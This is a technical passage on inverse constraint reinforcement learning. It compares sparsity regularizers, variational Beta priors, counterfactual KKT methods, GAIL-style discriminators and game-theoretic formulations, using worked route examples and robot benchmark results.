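Many constraints fit the same demonstrations, so an ICRL method needs a rule for choosing among them. Most methods are designed to favor a small constraint, and a regularizer is a term in the training objective that encodes this preference. The preference may reflect a belief that real constraints are small, or it may be a convenient way to get a single answer.

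### Counting forbidden pairs

Scobee and Sastry look for the smallest set of forbidden pairs that explains the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues write this as maximizing

log Φ(C) − μ|C|

over all sets C that no demonstration breaks. Φ(C) is again the probability that an expert unaware of C would have broken it, |C| is the number of forbidden pairs, and μ is the price of each pair.

Suppose each route in the three-route example, where the expert takes route 2, consists of a single pair. Forbidding route 1 gives log Φ = −0.41. Forbidding route 3 as well raises it by 0.13, to −0.28, so any μ above 0.13 leaves route 3 open.

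This threshold doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, as long as they all follow route 2. The formula also always forbids something, because log Φ is minus infinity for an empty set. Scobee and Sastry's own algorithm avoids this with a stopping threshold, which lets it return no constraint.

Subtracting μ|C| from the log-likelihood of the demonstrations solves both problems. Forbidding route 3 raises the log-likelihood of ten demonstrations of route 2 by 3.13, so μ has to be above 3.13 to keep route 3 open. By Bayes' rule, this value of μ corresponds to a prior under which each extra forbidden pair makes a constraint 23 times less probable. With a hundred demonstrations, the gain would be 31.3 and would exceed the same penalty, so route 3 would be forbidden. This is reasonable because an expert who was allowed to take route 3 would almost certainly have taken it at least once in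 a hundred demonstrations.

A minimal set can also be too small. If the whole lower bridge has collapsed, all six of its steps are impossible, but a minimal set forbids only one of them. An agent that starts halfway along the bridge could then walk over the remaining five. The count also depends on how we divide the space, because cutting each tile into four gives the same region four times as many tiles. Continuous states can't be counted this way, so neural methods penalize low scores instead.

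### The penalty on trajectory scores

Anwar and colleagues add the term

R(θ) = −δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|

to the log-likelihood, with the sum running over the expert's trajectories and the policy's. They introduce it because a network trained on limited data tends to overfit. The weight δ is at least 0 and less than 1. They set it to 0.5 for LapGridWorld and HalfCheetah and to 0.6 for Ant.

The likelihood averages over trajectories, while this term adds them up, so read literally the penalty gets stronger with every extra trajectory. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* writes it as an average, and the calculations below do the same for the expert's and the policy's trajectories separately. (The survey by Liu and colleagues prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would reward forbidding more.)

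Because ζ(τ) is always below 1, the absolute value changes nothing, and each trajectory contributes

δ ∇ζ(τ) = δ ζ(τ) Σₜ ∇log ζ(sₜ, aₜ)

to the gradient. The likelihood pushes the scores along a policy trajectory down with a strength of 1 in the same units, before any importance weighting. The penalty therefore cancels a fraction δζ(τ) of this downward push. That is up to half of it when δ = 0.5, but only if ζ(τ) is close to 1. The table shows the canceled fraction when every step has the same score.

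| Task | Steps | δ | All scores 0.9999 | All scores 0.999 | All scores 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LapGridWorld | 200 | 0.5 | 49% | 41% | 6.7% |
| Ant | 500 | 0.6 | 57% | 36% | 0.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,000 | 0.5 | 45% | 18% | 0.002% |

The penalty can lose its gradient on long trajectories because the product of many scores saturates, which also affects the forward step. A newly initialized network typically gives scores near 0.5, and the product of 200 such scores is about 10⁻⁶⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The penalty therefore has no gradient at the start of training. Its gradient becomes strong only when nearly all scores along a trajectory are above 0.999, and by then the constraint is already small there.

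A single forbidden step has a similar effect. If its score is 0.01, the penalty's gradient on every other step of that trajectory shrinks by a factor of 100, so the penalty does little to correct the scores of wrongly penalized steps.

### A per-step penalty

Averaging 1 − ζ(s, a) over steps avoids the long product of scores. The regularizer then pushes each step's log score upward with strength δζ(s, a), regardless of the other scores. The experiments may have used this version, since with the product, a weight of 0.5 would have almost no effect on HalfCheetah.

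With the same assumptions as in the earlier analysis of importance weights, where the network can set each score independently, the score of a pair now comes to rest at

ζ_new = ρ_expert / [ρ_policy / ζ_old − δ(ρ_expert + ρ_policy)].

If this is above 1 or the denominator is not positive, the score rises towards 1, provided that the expert visits the pair. The table uses a starting score of 0.8 and δ = 0.5.

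| Expert's share of steps at the pair | Policy's share | Resting score without penalty | Resting score with per-step penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.73 | 1 |

The penalty helps in the third row, where the policy visits a pair slightly more than the expert does, perhaps by chance. It stops the pair's score from drifting down, which is correct under a hard constraint because one visit by the expert proves that the pair is allowed.

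The first row matters more, because over-conservative constraints consist of pairs the expert never visits. For these pairs, the likelihood always pushes harder than the penalty when δ is below 1. Raising δ above 1 doesn't help much, because both pushes are proportional to how often the policy visits the pair. With high initial scores, a δ above 1 would make the penalty protect route 1 as well as route 3.

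The penalty measures how often trajectories pass through low-scoring pairs, not the size of the forbidden region. Forbidding a region that neither the expert nor the policy enters adds nothing to the penalty. This may partly explain why size penalties had little effect in the benchmark's grid-map test.

A penalty computed at points spread evenly over the state space would measure the constraint's size. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 for each route closed, out of three. At first the push on route 1 is −0.665 + 0.4 = −0.265, so route 1 closes. The policy then takes route 3 more often, but the push on route 3 is −0.269 + 0.4 = +0.131, so route 3 stays open. On a robot, however, most evenly spread points would be combinations of positions and speeds that never occur, and someone would have to choose the range to cover.

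### A distribution over each score

The variational method in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces the single score with a distribution over possible scores. For each pair, the network outputs two numbers, which the function log(1 + exp(x)) turns into positive parameters a and b. The score then follows a Beta distribution, with density proportional to

ζᵃ⁻¹ (1 − ζ)ᵇ⁻¹.

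The mean of a Beta(a, b) distribution is a/(a + b), and a larger a + b means more certainty. For example, Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but their standard deviations are 0.09 and 0.03.

Training maximizes the expected log-likelihood of the demonstrations minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the learned distribution to a prior, Beta(a₀, b₀). For one pair this divergence is

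KL = log [B(a₀, b₀) / B(a, b)] + (a − a₀)[ψ(a) − ψ(a + b)] + (b − b₀)[ψ(b) − ψ(a + b)],

where B is the beta function, which normalizes the distribution, and ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function.

The prior's parameters determine whether the method favors a small constraint. The table compares the KL penalty for classifying a state-action pair as probably allowed, Beta(9, 1), with the penalty for classifying it as probably forbidden, Beta(1, 9).

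| Prior | Prior mean | KL, probably allowed | KL, probably forbidden | Extra cost of forbidding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 1.07 | 3.24 | 2.17 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.9 | 0 | 21.74 | 21.74 |

Beta(1, 1) favors neither allowing nor forbidding and only penalizes certainty. The other two priors have the same mean, but their extra penalties differ by a factor of ten because the extra penalty is proportional to a₀ − b₀.

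Ten demonstrations of route 2 give evidence worth 10.9 for forbidding route 1 and then 3.1 for forbidding route 3. An extra penalty of 2.17 is too low to keep route 3 open, and a penalty of 21.74 is high enough to keep route 1 open too. A prior such as Beta(2.5, 0.5), with an extra penalty of about 5.4, would roughly separate the two routes, forbidding route 1 and leaving route 3 open. But choosing that prior requires knowing in advance how common forbidden pairs are.

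In Bayes' rule the prior counts once, so enough data can outweigh it. The variational method instead sums the KL divergence over every pair in the data, which makes training in small batches easier. Doubling the number of recordings then doubles both the evidence and the penalty for disagreeing with the prior. A further problem arises if the sum covers only the expert's recordings, because the prior then acts directly only on pairs already known from the demonstrations to be allowed.

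The KL term also limits the spread of each distribution, which Anwar and colleagues' penalty cannot do. The policy must satisfy all the constraints sampled from these distributions, so uncertainty makes it more cautious. A low violation rate may therefore come from this caution, even if the learned constraint is no closer to the true one.

### Selecting reliable negatives

Much of the policy behaviour that the likelihood gradient penalizes is safe. For example, a HalfCheetah policy that runs backwards past the forbidden line at −3 must first cross allowed ground. An ordinary classifier trained to separate expert pairs from policy pairs has the same problem. Its optimal output is ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_policy), which is 0.5 for a pair that the expert and the policy visit equally often, even though the expert's visits prove that the pair is allowed.

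Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier when only some of the positive examples have labels and the remaining data mixes positives and negatives. Here the expert's pairs are the positives and the policy's pairs are unlabeled. Peng and Billard's method takes this approach, first selecting reliably infeasible data from the policy. According to Liu and colleagues, it then trains the classifier on only this data and the expert's.

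The learned constraint depends on which of the policy's state-action pairs are used as negatives. One simple rule would be to keep only pairs that are far from every expert pair. This would remove the safe ground near HalfCheetah's starting point from the negatives and make the constraint smaller, which is justified because the expert has walked there. But distance alone isn't evidence that a pair is forbidden. A route the policy tries may be far from anything the expert did and still be safe. The rule could also miss a forbidden strip next to the expert's path, such as the edge of a cliff.

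The known reward provides better evidence of what is forbidden. If a policy trajectory earns more than an optimal expert's trajectory from the same starting state, it must contain a forbidden state-action pair.

### Optimality and counterfactuals

Zhang and colleagues build on this argument in Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), a method from October 2026. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions describe the best solution of a constrained problem. At such a solution, if a small change in behaviour would increase the reward, a constraint must be blocking that change. The demonstrations therefore contain some information about where the constraint boundary lies.

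Their network outputs a number g(s, a) that is zero or negative for allowed pairs. To match the notation used so far, we can set ζ = 1/(1 + exp(g)), which is at least 0.5 for allowed pairs. The first part of the loss applies four terms to each of the expert's steps:

- the squared length of the gradient that should be zero at an optimum, which combines the reward, the constraint and a learned model of the dynamics,
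- 10 max(g, 0)², which keeps the expert's steps allowed,
- 0.01 (λg)², which allows a non-zero multiplier λ only on the boundary, and
- 0.1 |g|, which keeps the expert's steps near the boundary.

In this method, λ is 100 times the sigmoid of g. Zhang and colleagues treat each step separately because training became unstable under the exact conditions, which link all the steps of a trajectory.

The last term pulls the boundary in towards the demonstrations, which is the opposite of what a sparsity penalty does. In all five robot tasks, removing the last term from a version of the method that already lacked the first and third terms increased the share of test data that the network allowed. On a hopping robot, the share rose from 9% to 45%.

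The second part of the loss generates better alternatives in simulation:

1. Fit a model of the dynamics to the expert's recordings.
2. Take 24 consecutive expert steps and add random noise to the actions, 64 times for each such window.
3. Run each altered sequence through the model, and add up its discounted reward and the estimated value of its final state.
4. Keep the sequences that beat the expert's own actions in the same model.
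5. Raise g along each of these until its average reaches a margin, which is 1 for the robots.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every sequence kept in step 4 breaks the constraint somewhere if the expert is globally optimal and the dynamics and values are exact. If a kept sequence never broke the constraint, we could follow its altered actions for 24 steps, continue in the best allowed way and earn more than the expert, which contradicts the expert's optimality. The value of the final state matters because a sequence may gain reward for 24 steps but end in a state with low future reward.

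The dynamics model and the value estimate both come only from expert data, and the altered sequences can fall far outside that data. For the robots, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 while actions range from −1 to 1, so about 60% of the altered action values end up at one of the limits. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that 92% to 100% of the kept sequences violated the true constraints. They did not report the rate for rejected sequences, so the high rate may partly reflect how often extreme actions break these constraints.

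Step 5 raises g along the whole sequence, although the proof guarantees only that at least one step is forbidden. On the hopping robot, about a quarter of the states in the kept sequences were allowed.

### Results without unsafe data

The main comparison uses five simulated robot tasks with 50,000 expert transitions each. The constraints limit forward speed for Ant_ls and Walker_ls, joint speeds for BlockedAnt, foot-joint angle for BlockedHopper, and backward position for HalfCheetah. The main competitor, ICSDICE, learns from the same demonstrations and 200,000 further transitions, which may include constraint violations.

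The table shows the share of these further transitions that each constraint allows and the average number of violations in 1,000 steps by a policy trained with the learned constraint.

| Task | Allowed by true constraint | Allowed by optimality terms only | Allowed by CF-KKT | Violations, ICSDICE | Violations, CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant_ls | 77% | 99% | 68% | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| BlockedAnt | 63% | 89% | 53% | 82.3 | 15.3 |
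| BlockedHopper | 45% | 59% | 24% | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 51% | 39% | 36% | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker_ls | 26% | 69% | 20% | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The counterfactuals alone produced a constraint that allowed nothing in any task. The HalfCheetah policy trained with it had no violations but earned no reward. The optimality terms alone usually produced a constraint that allowed too much. CF-KKT, which combines the two, came closer to the share that the true constraint allows, but still allowed less in every task.

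CF-KKT learns its constraint without unsafe data, but the violation counts come from policies that Zhang and colleagues trained on the larger dataset, after removing the transitions that the learned constraint forbids. A robot with only safe recordings would need another way to train its policy.

The method also depends on an accurate reward. On BlockedAnt, replacing the true reward formula with a neural network trained to predict it raised violations from 15.3 to 89.4. Training the network to match the reward's gradients as well reduced violations only to 67.0.

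Zhang and colleagues also tested the method in four two-dimensional mazes, where they could compare the learned region with the true one. They measured the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. To put the methods on a common scale, they marked the 15% of grid points with each method's highest constraint values as unsafe. The learned regions were therefore all about the same size, so the test compares their position and shape but can't show which method forbids too much.

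A more direct way to limit the constraint is to fix its form in advance. For HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the robot must stay on one side of an unknown position, which leaves a single number to learn. From one demonstration, they estimated the position as −2.98 (the true value was −3). ICSDICE with the same assumption gave −1.23, which forbids many safe positions. For BlockedAnt, with the same kind of constraint and the same true value, Zhang and colleagues' method gave −2.05. Fixing the form rules out irregular forbidden regions, but the boundary can still be in the wrong place, and someone has to know the right form beforehand.

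## The feasibility network as an adversarial discriminator

ICRL trains a network to score an expert's behavior above a policy's, then retrains the policy to avoid low scores. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) alternates between similar steps, but it is given no reward and aims only to copy the expert. The two methods also train their networks with different loss functions, which affects whether a learned constraint remains once the policy behaves like the expert.

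### Imitation by telling the expert and the policy apart

GAIL builds on generative adversarial networks, which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) used to produce artificial images. A generator network produces samples, and a discriminator network estimates the probability that a sample is real data. Training alternates between improving these estimates and changing the generator so that the discriminator assigns its samples a higher probability of being real.

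Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the images with state-action pairs. The policy takes the place of the generator, and the expert's recordings are the real data. If we write the discriminator as ζ, the objective is

min over π, max over ζ:  E_expert[log ζ(s, a)] + E_policy[log(1 − ζ(s, a))].

Maximizing over ζ is standard binary classifier training. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, with label 1 for expert pairs and 0 for policy pairs. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) uses the same labels, while Ho and Ermon use the opposite ones. The policy then learns by reinforcement learning, with log(1 − ζ) as the cost of each step.

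With the best possible discriminator, the objective equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to constants. The divergence is zero only if the policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the expert does.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the robots, the policy reached at least 70% of the expert's performance at almost every dataset size. On a 3D humanoid it matched the expert, while behavior cloning never got above 60%. GAIL needed few demonstrations but about as much simulation as it took to train the expert from its reward.

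### Two gradients for the same network

The feasibility network computes a number x, called the logit, and turns it into a score with the sigmoid function, ζ = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Two derivatives are enough to compare the losses:

d log ζ / dx = 1 − ζ,  d log(1 − ζ) / dx = −ζ.

An expert sample contributes log ζ to both the constraint likelihood and the cross-entropy objective, so it pushes the logit up with strength 1 − ζ in each. A policy sample contributes −log ζ to the likelihood and log(1 − ζ) to the cross-entropy objective, so it pushes the logit down with strength 1 − ζ under the likelihood and ζ under cross-entropy. The table leaves out importance weights and regularizers.

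| Score ζ | Upward push, expert sample, both losses | Downward push, policy sample, likelihood | Downward push, policy sample, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An untrained network gives scores near 0.5, so the first update is nearly the same under both losses. The losses differ most when scores are near 0 or 1. If a forbidden pair has a score of 0.99, cross-entropy corrects it about a hundred times faster than the likelihood does. If the score is already 0.01, further visits by the policy barely lower the logit under cross-entropy, but still lower it at almost full strength under the likelihood.

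To get the total push on a pair, we weight the samples by how often the expert and the policy visit it:

likelihood: (1 − ζ)(ρ_expert − ρ_policy),

cross-entropy: ρ_expert − ζ(ρ_expert + ρ_policy).

### After a perfect match

When the policy visits every pair as often as the expert does, both occupancy measures equal ρ. The likelihood push is then zero for any value of ζ, so the network keeps the scores that produced the match. The cross-entropy push is ρ(1 − 2ζ), which moves every score towards one half because no classifier can do better than guess whether a pair came from the expert or the policy.

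Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward because at its optimum it outputs 0.5 for all states and actions. The optimal discriminator doesn't encode a constraint either, since it assigns allowed behavior a cost of 0.5 per step. However, the loss fixes the output at 0.5 only for state-action pairs that the expert or the policy visits. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the discriminator doesn't need to be defined elsewhere.

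Forbidden pairs are among the unvisited ones, so their low scores from earlier rounds may last for a while. But the loss does nothing to keep them low, and updates that pull nearby pairs towards 0.5 may raise them too. In the two-bridge example, the score of the lion's bridge could drift up until the policy crosses it again, and the next update would push it back down.

The likelihood avoids this drift, but it also leaves any mistakes in place once the learned policy perfectly matches the expert. For example, if the network has wrongly forbidden a route that the expert never takes, that route stays forbidden.

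A classifier can keep the constraint if its formula includes the reward and the policy's own probabilities. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* describes such a discriminator for learning a reward. For a constraint with a known reward, the equivalent is

D(τ) = q(τ) / (q(τ) + π(τ)),  where q(τ) = exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z.

Only ζ and Z are learned here. At a perfect match, D is still one half, but this now means that q equals the expert's distribution, and ζ can take any values that make the two equal.

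In the three-route example with route 1 forbidden and β = 1, the expert's probabilities are 0, 0.731 and 0.269. Dividing each by the exponential of its route's reward (20.09, 7.39 and 2.72) gives 0, 0.099 and 0.099. These are the correct scores up to a common factor, with zero for the forbidden route and equal values for the two allowed ones.

The paper proves that training this discriminator with cross-entropy gives the same gradient as maximum entropy likelihood, provided Z is also optimized. So the plain classifier loses the constraint because it leaves out the reward and the policy's probabilities, not because it uses cross-entropy.

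D scores whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that this led to very poor learning because the estimates varied too much, so they scored single state-action pairs instead. The function learned for a pair then also reflects what follows the action in the training environment, which makes it harder to reuse in other environments.

### The two adversarial baselines

Anwar and colleagues compare ICRL with two baselines that use a plain classifier.

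| Method | Network training | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| ICRL | Constraint likelihood | Maximize r, with an adaptive λ on the learned cost |
| Binary classifier | Cross-entropy | Maximize r, with an adaptive λ on the learned cost |
| GAIL-Constraint | Cross-entropy | Maximize r + log ζ, with no λ |

The binary classifier has the same forward step as ICRL, so comparing the two tests the loss more directly. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that this baseline does not rely on the maximum entropy framework, and argues that the learned constraint is often less identifiable as a result.

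GAIL-Constraint gives GAIL the known reward to make the comparison fairer. It enforces the constraint through the reward, with log ζ as a barrier. GAIL's original cost, log(1 − ζ), would not enforce the constraint because it is never positive and so can only make a step more attractive.

A discriminator output near 0.5 affects the two baselines differently. With the binary classifier, a 1,000-step run that matches the expert then has an undiscounted cost of 500. Because the budget is zero, λ rises quickly and reward falls. With GAIL-Constraint, a score of 0.5 adds log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 to the reward at every step. If all runs have the same length, this constant does not change which policy is best. This difference may help explain why GAIL-Constraint matched ICRL on the robots used for training while the binary classifier did much worse.

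In tasks where runs differ in length, the same constant favors shorter routes. It would take 6.9 points from the expert's 10-step walk over the upper bridge.

With β = 1 and a matching entropy bonus, maximizing r + log ζ also removes the mismatch between ICRL's forward step and its likelihood gradient. Combining this forward step with the likelihood would follow the derivation most faithfully, but neither baseline does this.

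Without a multiplier, the network alone has to make the penalty large enough. The lower bridge earns 4 points more than the upper one. If all other scores are close to 1, the score of the lion's step has to fall below exp(−4), or about 0.018, before the policy takes the upper bridge.

Cross-entropy is slow to produce large penalties because its downward push on a score weakens as the score falls. If the policy keeps visiting a forbidden pair and the network takes plain gradient steps from a score of 0.5, reaching a penalty of 10 takes about 390 times as long as reaching a penalty of 4. Under the likelihood, it takes only about twice as long. The Adam optimizer rescales its steps, which should reduce this difference in practice.

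### A game between a policy and a constraint

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, derive a similar method without a probability model of the expert. They describe it as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. The policy player solves

maximize J(π)  subject to  Jᶜ(π) ≤ Jᶜ(π_expert),

and the constraint player chooses the cost function c, from a given class, that makes Jᶜ(π) − Jᶜ(π_expert) as large as possible. Each round has two steps:

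1. Train a policy under the current cost, with the expert's own cost as the budget.
2. Choose a new cost that best separates all the policies trained so far from the expert, with a regularizer to keep the cost from changing too abruptly.

At the end, the method returns the cost that does best on validation data.

If we use 1 − ζ as the cost, the constraint player's objective pushes the logit of a pair with strength

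ζ(1 − ζ)(ρ_expert − ρ_policy).

This has the same sign as the likelihood push and is also zero at a perfect match. The separation in step 2 also includes earlier policies, so the network still trains on violations from the first rounds even after the current policy has stopped committing them. This would also help a plain classifier, because the old visits would keep the scores of forbidden pairs low.

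In their experiments, Kim and colleagues fit the constraint network by regression. The network's output is a cost between 0 and 1, and training minimizes its squared distance from a label, which is 1 for the policy's data and −1 for the expert's. If the network could set each cost separately, the result would be

c = (ρ_policy − ρ_expert) / (ρ_policy + ρ_expert),

or zero where this is negative. This is twice the cross-entropy cost minus 1, so the two losses extract the same information but place the zero differently.

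| Expert's share of steps at the pair | Policy's share | Cost from cross-entropy | Cost from regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.20 | 0 |

With regression, behavior that the expert and the policy share has no cost, which is correct under a hard constraint.

Kim and colleagues also prove that, in at least one round, the policy earns at least as much reward as the expert and its true cost exceeds the expert's by at most ε̄T. Here T is the number of steps, and ε̄ is the constraint player's average regret, or how much worse its choices were per step than the best fixed cost in hindsight. With enough rounds, ε̄ approaches zero. If ε̄ is 0.01 on a 1,000-step task, the policy's total cost could exceed the expert's by up to 10.

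The reward part of the proof holds because the expert always meets a budget equal to its own cost, so the best policy within that budget earns at least as much reward as the expert. The safety part assumes that the candidate cost functions include the true one and form a convex set, but the functions a neural network can represent generally do not form a convex set. The theory also allows negative costs, which a hard constraint rules out.

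### Demonstrations from several tasks

The game can still produce an over-conservative constraint. A policy with an entropy bonus visits every reachable state at least occasionally, so the constraint player gains by forbidding every state the expert never visits.

Kim and colleagues use demonstrations from several tasks with different rewards but the same dynamics and constraint. They train one policy per task under a common cost, then update that cost using the data from all the tasks. They restrict the search to costs under which every demonstrated expert is safe.

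In the three-route example, suppose the first task has its usual rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and its expert takes route 2. A second task has rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and its expert takes route 3. The table shows how much more often the maximum entropy policy takes each route than the expert does. This difference is the constraint player's gain from forbidding that route.

| Route | Task 1 | Task 2 | Both tasks |
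|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.665 | +0.090 | +0.755 |
| 2 | −0.755 | +0.245 | −0.510 |
| 3 | +0.090 | −0.335 | −0.245 |

With only the first task, forbidding either route 1 or route 3 brings a gain. With both tasks, only forbidding route 1 does, which is the correct answer.

A new task can also reveal a hidden constraint. In the lion example, nobody uses the 12-step crossing, because the upper bridge is shorter. If the crossing is the shortest route for another errand, seeing the expert use it proves that it is safe, while seeing the expert avoid it suggests a second lion.

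Recovering the whole constraint may take many tasks. Kim and colleagues prove that the cost function is unique up to scale if there are as many suitably different expert policies as state-action pairs, and if the constraint reduces the reward each expert can earn. A grid with 100 cells and four actions would require 400 policies. They consider this too demanding, and unnecessary if only some states are worth visiting. They also prove a weaker result for tasks drawn from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, the learned constraint gives nearly expert-level reward and safety on average over new tasks. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints.

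### Experiments on an ant robot and a maze

Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task version on a simulated four-legged ant. One experiment limited its speed to 0.75, and the other kept it on one side of a sloping line. They fixed the form of each constraint, so the method had to learn only the speed limit or the slope of the line.

The experiments compared the method with an adapted version of Chou and colleagues' method, which fits the constraint only once. Both methods used the same regression, so the comparison mainly tests whether it helps to keep retraining the policy and refitting the constraint. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

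| Constraint | Method | Error in the learned number | Reward relative to expert | True cost relative to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Game, round 1 | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | Game, round 10 | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Position | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Game, round 1 | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | Game, round 10 | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Chou and colleagues, adapted | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

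By round 10, the learned numbers were almost exact and the policies earned slightly more reward than the expert, though the speed-limited policy was still a little less safe. Repetition clearly helped, but these tests provide little evidence about recovering a constraint whose form is unknown.

The maze experiment is more informative because a deep network had to learn the walls without being told their shape. The ant can walk through the walls, but each step inside one has a cost of 1. There are ten tasks, each with its goal in a different cell of the rightmost column, and two starting positions. The evaluation divides the maze into 100 cells, 36 wall and 64 open, and marks a cell as forbidden if the network's average output there exceeds 0.5.

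| How the constraint was learned | Walls found, out of 36 | Open cells wrongly forbidden, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 36 | 15 |
| Average of ten single-task networks | 36 | 16 |
| Maximum of ten single-task networks | 36 | 33 |
| One network trained on all ten tasks | 36 | 0 |

The single-task network forbade seven of the ten goal cells, so it would have been useless for most of the other tasks. The averaged and maximum versions used demonstrations from all ten tasks and still failed, so more data alone does not explain the improvement. If only one expert crosses an open cell, the networks trained on the other nine tasks may classify it as forbidden. Training on the combined data corrects this, because a single expert's visit is evidence that the cell is allowed.

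The ten evaluation tasks were the same as the training tasks, and their goals covered the whole rightmost column. The experiment therefore shows that varied demonstrations can remove false walls but does not test the guarantee for new tasks.

### What the reward and the budget add

The feasibility network tends to forbid too much because, like GAIL's discriminator, it can use any difference between the policy and the expert, whether or not that difference relates to safety. In ICRL, the known reward makes these differences more relevant to the constraint. GAIL's first policy acts more or less at random, so its discriminator begins by learning to reject aimless behavior. After ICRL's first full training run, the policy already pursues the reward well, so it differs from the expert mostly where the expert gave up reward.

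The known reward also helps to separate forbidden behavior from low-reward behavior. In the three-route example, the expert takes route 3 only 27% of the time because route 2 has a higher reward. A method that ignores the reward can learn only that the expert prefers route 2. If the likelihood includes the reward, this preference can be explained without forbidding either route.

The constrained forward step lets the policy depart from the expert's behavior wherever this increases reward and keeps the cost within the budget. By contrast, learning a cost and then optimizing it amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure, as Ho and Ermon show, with the learned costs acting as Lagrange multipliers. Without a regularizer, the occupancy measures must match exactly for every state-action pair, so the policy has to copy the expert's inefficiencies too.

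Kim and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the expert's actions on the ant task. The learned constraints were no longer exact, but the policies earned more reward than the noisy expert and were just as safe. However, their single-task method sets the policy's cost budget to the expert's own cost, so if the expert breaks the true constraint, the policy may break it as much.

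## Learning a constraint or a reward penalty

ICRL is a game between a policy and a constraint, with a Lagrange multiplier λ that keeps the policy's cost within the budget. It therefore involves three nested optimization problems, with the constraint outermost, then λ, then the policy. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that the optimization over λ is unnecessary. Without it, the method learns a penalty to subtract from the known reward, which makes it a form of inverse reinforcement learning. A penalty is easier to learn than a constraint, but it may stop preventing violations if the reward changes.

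### Three nested optimizations

Kim and colleagues turn the safety condition in their game into a penalty with multiplier λ and reorder the optimizations, which gives

max over c, max over λ ≥ 0, min over π:  [J(π_expert) − λJᶜ(π_expert)] − [J(π) − λJᶜ(π)].

The innermost level trains the policy on the reward r − λc, the middle level adjusts λ, and the outermost level sets the cost c. Liu and colleagues write the same three levels with an entropy bonus and a separate term for the budget.

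For any c and λ, the innermost minimum is at most zero, because the policy can always copy the expert. It is exactly zero when no policy does better than the expert on r − λc. In the two-bridge example, let k be λ times the cost of the lower route. The lower route earns −6 − k and the expert's route earns −10, so the minimum is k − 4 when k < 4 and zero when k ≥ 4.

The objective depends only on the product of λ and c, so halving c and doubling λ changes nothing.

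### Absorbing the multiplier into the cost

Hugessen and colleagues use this to remove λ. Suppose that whenever the class of candidate costs contains c, it also contains every positive multiple of c. The method can then learn λc directly, and the problem becomes

max over c, min over π:  [J(π_expert) − Jᶜ(π_expert)] − [J(π) − Jᶜ(π)].

Fixing λ at 1 can't raise the maximum, because it only removes options, and it can't lower the maximum, because λc is in the class for every λ. The problem therefore reduces to inverse reinforcement learning for a reward of the form r − c, where r is known.

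The theorem requires a convex cone, a class closed under addition and positive scaling, but this part of the proof uses only closure under scaling.

The learned cost 1 − ζ does not meet the scaling condition, because a sigmoid network can't produce a cost above 1. Doubling a cost of 0.8, for example, would require 1.6. If we removed λ but kept this cost, penalizing only the lion's step would take less than 1 point from the lower route, which is 4 points better than the upper one. To outweigh those 4 points, the network would have to penalize at least five of the route's six steps, so the learned constraint would cover more steps than necessary. We could multiply 1 − ζ by a trainable positive factor, but that factor would play the same role as λ.

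A network with a linear output meets the condition, because doubling the weights and bias of its last layer doubles every cost. The GAIL-Constraint baseline is also a penalty method of this kind, since its penalty, −log ζ, can be arbitrarily large.

### What the equivalence leaves out

Besides scaling, the reduction assumes a single task, or at least a single value of λ. Suppose a soft constraint allows the lower bridge in one run out of ten, and using it gains 4 points on one errand and 40 on another. The expert on each errand crosses it in 10% of runs. Mixing the two routes is optimal under a penalty only if both routes then earn the same, so explaining the first expert requires a penalty of exactly 4 and explaining the second requires exactly 40. No single penalty explains both experts, but a cost of 1 with a separate λ for each errand does. Kim and colleagues argue that ordinary inverse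 reinforcement learning on the combined data is not enough because the penalty must be scaled separately for each task.

Even on the first errand alone, a penalty of 4 makes every mixture of the two routes equally good, including crossing every time, so it explains the expert's behavior but doesn't enforce the 10% limit. A hard constraint avoids both problems in this example, because any penalty above 40 keeps both experts off the bridge.

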